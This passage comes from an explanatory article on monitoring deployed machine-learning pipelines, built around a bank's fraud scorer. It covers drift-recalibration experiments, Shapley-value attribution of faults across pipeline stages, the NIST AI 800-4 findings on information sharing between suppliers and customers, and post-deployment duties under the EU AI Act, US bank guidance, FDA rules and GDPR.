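| Per 1,000 requests | Labels from people | Wrong automatic decisions |
|---|---|---|
| New topics: retraining loop | 110 | 65 |
| New topics: threshold re-set | 302 | 37 |
| Swapped labels: retraining loop | 133 | 69 |
| Swapped labels: threshold re-set | 572 | 20 |

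Avoiding one wrong decision took about seven extra labels with new topics and about nine with swapped labels. The extra labels may be worthwhile when a wrong decision refuses a customer's hotel payment, but only if the bank has enough investigators. When nothing had changed, re-setting the threshold still required 97 more labels per 1,000 requests than the loop did.

How quickly a strategy discards old evidence also matters. The recalibration strategy reduced each label's weight by 10% per window. When Brom and Weigang raised this to 20%, the share of broken windows fell from 57% to 26% with new topics and from 38% to 22% with swapped labels. With new topics, fewer windows were broken than when they re-set the threshold, but the total cost was higher.

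These rankings are tentative. Re-setting the threshold was not the rival in the registered test because it came last in the tuning runs, which used shorter streams. A window counts as broken whether its accuracy is 94.9% or 80%. All three changes were artificial, and on real news headlines from successive years, the registered comparison found no difference in the five transitions where the frozen model had clearly become less accurate. The labels were also correct, whereas a bank's labels come from investigators, who make mistakes.

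Even the best of the nine strategies failed to meet its guarantee in more than a third of the windows after new topics appeared, and the faster recalibration still failed in about a quarter. Brom and Weigang conclude that drift this severe calls for a human decision about the model. To make that decision, people need to know what has gone wrong.

### Finding the component at fault

To find which stage caused a wrong final decision, an analyst can replace one stage's output with the correct one and rerun every later stage. If the final decision becomes right, correcting that stage's output is enough to fix the case.

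Suppose an audit finds 100 genuine payments that the bank refused. The analyst suspects the merchant database, which supplies the country, and the customer profile, which supplies past spending:

| Output that the analyst corrects | Wrong refusals that disappear |
|---|---|
| Merchant's country | 30 |
| Customer profile | 10 |
| Both | 70 |

Testing one stage at a time would account for only 40 of the 100 refusals. Another 30 have two faults, and those payments go through only if the analyst corrects both. The remaining 30 must come from the scorer, the blocking rule or some other input.

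The Shapley value, a formula from game theory, divides the credit for a joint effect by averaging what each correction adds over every order in which the analyst could make them. Correcting the country removes 30 refusals if it comes first and 60 if it comes second, so its share is 45. The customer profile's share is the average of 10 and 40, which is 25. The shares add up to the 70 refusals that the two corrections remove together. With five stages, the analyst must run 32 combinations. Brom and Weigang used the same calculation to find which words in a request had determined a decision, with up to 256 combinations per request.

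A Shapley value divides responsibility but doesn't predict what a repair will achieve. If the bank corrects only the merchant database, 30 refusals disappear, not 45.

Nobody knows the correct probability of fraud for a single payment, so the analyst can't replace a score in the same way. Using the true outcome would show what a perfect scorer could achieve, which no real scorer can match. Running the same payments through the last version that worked well is a more useful test. The bank can do this only if it has kept the old version, the inputs and a record of which version produced each score.

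A correct output can also make the final result worse if a later stage has adapted to the error, as the travel-card team's model did. The analyst would wrongly conclude that the scorer was not at fault unless the test also removed that team's correction.

Attribution methods such as REPA estimate how much of the change in each stage came from earlier stages, without needing the correct outputs. However, they depend on past measurements of how each stage responds to errors, and drift can make those measurements outdated.

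Brom and Weigang found a weak component in their own loop by replacing one part at a time and rerunning the loop on the same 60 streams of each kind. The weak component set a new threshold after retraining. It relied on recent labels, many of them from difficult cases that the model had passed to people. When they used Learn then Test for that step, the share of broken windows fell by 22 percentage points with swapped labels and by 6 with new topics. Another part of the loop compared each retrained model with the old one before adopting it. Removing this check lowered the cost in both cases, so it had been rejecting useful models.

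After repairing the faulty stage, the bank still has to deal with the outputs already in use. Suppose version 14 gave wrong scores from 3 March to 10 April. The bank can find the affected payments in the version records and use the register to find the systems that may have used those scores. It can then recalculate the three-month averages and the credit limits based on them. Before releasing the repaired scorer, it should replay the test cases through every registered consumer, because some of them may have adapted to the old scores.

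### What suppliers and customers don't tell each other

A register works inside one bank because the bank controls access to the scores. When a chain spans several companies, a supplier may not know how its customers use an output and may change it without their knowledge.

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) documents this problem for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The report, also known as NIST AI 800-4, draws on 87 papers and three workshops in 2025 with more than 200 participants from companies, universities and government.

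Rao and colleagues call the current arrangements for sharing information immature. According to research they cite, the developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know how people use it unless the companies that deploy it collect and share that information. Workshop participants complained that, as customers, they couldn't see what outside applications did with their data. They also asked what information companies should pass up and down the supply chain, and in which circumstances.

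Companies have several reasons not to share information about failures. Activity logs may contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent. Details of a model may be trade secrets, and a company that reports its own failures may expose itself to lawsuits. Even a company willing to report a fault may not know where to send the report, because no central body exists to receive it. Participants also disagreed or were unsure about who should monitor a system and who should repair it after an incident.

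Within one organisation, logs are often scattered across separate systems, and true outcomes are late, expensive to collect or missing. Some participants also found monitoring too expensive.

NIST AI 800-4 lists problems and open questions but sets no requirements. It focuses on generative AI but describes its concepts as relevant to other kinds of machine learning. The quotations come from notes of the discussions, so the report is better evidence of what practitioners find difficult than of how common each difficulty is.

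### What the law requires after deployment

Legal duties fill only part of this gap. The broadest are in the European Union's AI Act. Under Article 72, the provider of a high-risk system must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems. Article 26 requires organisations that use a high-risk system to monitor it and to inform the provider of risks and serious incidents.

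The Act treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk but makes an exception for systems that detect financial fraud. The imaginary bank's credit-limit model would therefore probably fall under these duties, while the fraud scorer that feeds it might not.

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July moved the date for stand-alone systems, including those used for credit assessment, to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The date for AI built into products such as medical devices is 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, an association of leasing companies.

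On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced the model risk guidance that US banks had followed since 2011. They also withdrew a 1997 guide to examining credit-scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The new guidance mainly concerns banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it is not binding. RegReport's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026) quotes one of the agencies as saying that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*. It would therefore apply to a conventional fraud scorer but not to an investigator's language-model assistant.

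The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires manufacturers of AI that qualifies as a medical device to report deaths and serious injuries that the device may have caused. Hospitals must report deaths to both the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer. Since 2 February 2026, the FDA's quality rules have incorporated the international standard ISO 13485, which requires manufacturers to gather feedback on devices already in use. A manufacturer can also ask the FDA to authorise a plan for future changes to a model, and then make those changes without a new application. A gradual loss of accuracy may still go unreported if nobody connects it with an injury.

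These rules mostly govern relations between a supplier, the organisation that uses its system and a regulator, so they may not cover a company that only buys the resulting scores. But under Article 19 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation that corrects someone's personal data must tell everyone it disclosed the data to, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. If the bank corrected a wrong fraud score, it would probably have to tell any other lender it had passed the score to.

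But the duty begins only once the bank has corrected the score, and it doesn't cover planned changes such as a new version of the scorer. A lender that wants earlier warning has to negotiate for it. Its contract could require a version number with every score, advance notice of new versions, a period when both versions are available, and a deadline for reporting suspected errors.
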